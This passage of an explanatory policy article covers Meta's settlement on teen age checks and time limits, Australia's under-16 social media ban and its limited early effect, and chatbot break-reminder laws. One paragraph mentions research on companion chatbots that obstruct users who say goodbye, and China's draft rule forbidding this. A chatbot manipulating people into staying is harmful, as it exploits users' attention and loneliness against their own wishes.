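All these rules depend on Meta knowing who is under 18. The settlement caps the share of minors that Meta's age checks may mistake for adults. Within a year, commercial methods must misclassify no more than 10% of users aged 16 and 17 and 3% of those aged 13 to 15. The limits for Meta's own methods start at 14% and 7% and fall to 10% and 5% after two years.

In a group of 1,000 users aged 16 and 17, up to 140 could escape the restrictions in the first year without trying. The figures leave out users who trick the system, for example by having an older brother sit in front of the camera. Meta has to limit repeated attempts and look for signs that an "adult" account belongs to a teenager, but a method could still meet the target even if many determined teenagers got past it.

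The auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data, and can report concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan, but it does not have to follow the auditor's other recommendations. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently have to keep the reports confidential. If so, parents would have to trust that the limits work without seeing the auditor's findings.

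### Australia's minimum age of 16

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required large platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts. In January 2026 the government said that companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, nearly two for every Australian aged 8 to 15.

The fall in use was far smaller. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed more than 4,000 people for a two-year study of the ban (The News International's *Most Australian teens still active on social media despite ban* (2026)). Reuters' *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) reports that the share of children with accounts fell from 52% to 42%, but more than eight in ten teenagers were still using social media three months after the ban began. Most children aged 10 to 15 used social media as often in March as before, and their parents knew less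 about it (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study* (2026)).

Many of the removed accounts may have been duplicates or long unused, and some children may have opened new ones. Children can also legally watch YouTube without logging in. The number of removed accounts is therefore a poor measure of whether children are using social media less.

A smaller study in the British Medical Journal followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 from before the ban until three months after it started. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that more than 85% of the under-16s still used restricted platforms. About two thirds of participants had faced an age check, often just a request for their age or a photo. Some had used a fake account (15% to 19%) or someone else's account (9% to 29%).

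Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose among those over 16, whom the law doesn't cover. The ban may have caused part of that difference. But with so few participants, the difference could be due to chance, and the older group might have increased their use anyway as they got older.

Children do not seem to have turned to AI chatbots instead. Holt (2026), in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, reports no significant change in their chatbot use, although nearly 22% of children were on Pinterest, which the ban does not cover. Most children's social media use has hardly changed, so the early results give no reason to expect a measurable gain in sleep or well-being yet.

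The government compares the ban to a minimum drinking age (iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026)). Some teenagers drink despite the age limit, but few people think shops should therefore sell alcohol to 12-year-olds. The law might also work better on children who have never had an account than on 14-year-olds who had to give one up. To find out, researchers will need to compare today's 10-year-olds, when they reach 13, with children who were 13 when the ban began.

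### Other countries and the EU

Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye have moved towards similar laws, according to Xinhua. Platformer counted at least ten countries that had passed or introduced bans by August 2026. Some US states regulate features instead. New York's SAFE for Kids Act requires platforms to get a parent's consent before showing a minor an algorithmic feed or sending overnight notifications about it.

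The European Commission planned to propose a Digital Fairness Act in the last quarter of 2026. This consumer law would cover addictive design and manipulative interfaces, among other practices. It could set rules for games, shops and smaller apps that fall outside the Digital Services Act's duties for very large platforms. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have to agree on any proposal before it becomes law, so companies do not yet have to follow it.

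### Break reminders for chatbots

Lawmakers have applied the pause prompt to companion chatbots. Under California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, companies must remind users they know to be minors to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. The reminder must appear at least every three hours of continued conversation. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a reminder every three hours that the user is not talking to a human. It applies to users of all ages but doesn't require companies to suggest a break. Draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 would require a pop-up after two hours of continuous use.

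No published trial appears to have tested whether these reminders reduce use. Three hours is also far above the average use in the four-week ChatGPT trial, where even the group with the emotionally engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day. The reminder would reach a small minority, perhaps including those who most need it, but it would miss someone who talks to a companion for two and a half hours every night. Being told that a companion isn't human might also hurt a lonely person without making it easier to leave.

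The experiments on goodbyes suggest a more precise rule, that a chatbot should let users go when they say they are leaving. China's draft has a similar rule, which would forbid companies to obstruct users who want to leave an emotional companion service. An inspector could test compliance by saying goodbye a few hundred times, as De Freitas and colleagues did. California's legislators considered banning unpredictable rewards and other tactics that encourage excessive engagement, but dropped the ban before passing SB 243.

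Chatbot companies have begun to estimate ages too. OpenAI announced a "ChatGPT for Teens" mode in August 2026 and said it used more than 2,000 signals to detect whether someone was under 18 (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Here's what is changing for teens on Instagram and Facebook*). Such rules also depend on the company staying in business. The company behind Character.AI is in bankruptcy, and state attorneys general have raised concerns in the case about its safety practices and the sensitive information it holds (Tennessee Attorney General (2026)).

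### Privacy, isolated teenagers and parents

EFF's main objection is that age checks affect everyone. Meta has to assess adults as well to find the teenagers, and if new users decline, it will treat them as teenagers after two weeks. The settlement sets no limit on how many adults the checks may misclassify, though users can appeal. It requires Meta to delete data gathered only for age checks after a "reasonable" period, which it doesn't define, and lets Meta keep some technical records for longer.

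These drawbacks are easier to justify for a rule that needs an age check than for one that doesn't. A regulator could require a working autoplay switch or a "load more" button for all users without requiring age checks. EFF says time limits and scheduled pauses would be useful for everyone if users controlled them, but it objects that Meta will impose them on teenagers.

Teenagers who rely on online friends could lose the most from limits on social media. Sam, the anxious 15-year-old with friends in fan communities, would lose most of his time with them under a two-hour limit on every platform. But he is also losing sleep and falling behind at school. He would lose less under a limit that leaves messaging available at night than under a minimum age of 16, which would close his accounts. He would probably still need help with his anxiety, as well as less time online in the evening.

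Parental supervision brings a different risk. A teenager who wants more time has to link her account to a parent's, which lets the parent see the names of her contacts and everyone who messages her. For a gay teenager with hostile parents, that could be worse than the time limit. Meta could reduce the risk by letting parents extend the time without seeing whom their child talks to.

Critics also say the settlement leaves too much to parents. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation, told Bansal and Hendrix that parents shouldn't have to police their children. This is a fair complaint about the feed and autoplay, which keep their old defaults. It is weaker for the daily limit and the night block, which apply unless a parent lifts them, though parents who leave them in place may still face arguments about them every evening.

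Some lawyers object to states setting these limits through settlements, an objection that would apply even if every limit worked. Keller argues that settlements let states obtain rules that the First Amendment would stop them from passing as laws, and that the public, including children, has little chance to challenge them.

### Finding out whether the changes work

Meta has to introduce the new settings anyway, so it could randomise when each teenager gets them. If half of its teenage users got the daily limit three months before the rest, researchers could compare the two groups during those three months. It would be better to randomise whole schools, because a limit may work differently when a teenager's friends have it too. Florida did not join the settlement, so if Meta leaves teenagers' settings there unchanged, researchers could also compare them with teenagers in neighbouring states,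 though they would have to allow for Florida's own social media law.

The limit will affect few users directly, so a trial could easily miss its effects. As a rule of thumb, a trial needs about 16/*d*² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations (SD). In the trial that paid adults to cut down, well-being rose by 0.09 SD, and detecting a gain of that size would take about 2,000 teenagers per group. But if only 7.7% reach the limit and nobody else benefits, the average gain falls to about 0.007 SD, and each group would need more than 300,000 teenagers. Researchers would do better to recruit teenagers who already spend more than two hours a day on Meta's apps.

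They should also collect their own data. Meta's records would show a fall in Instagram use even if users spent all of that time on TikTok instead, whereas a log on the phone would record use of both apps. The settlement sets up an independent foundation to which Meta will give data from users who consent. These users may have less to hide or worry more about their phones than those who refuse, so the foundation should compare the two groups.

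Before the roll-out begins, the researchers should publish the outcomes they will measure and the size of change they would count as success. Otherwise Meta could present a fall in Instagram use as success, and its critics could pick whichever survey question got worse as evidence of failure. Sensible outcomes include total time across all apps, sleep recorded by a wristband, and the share of teenagers who tried to stop and couldn't.
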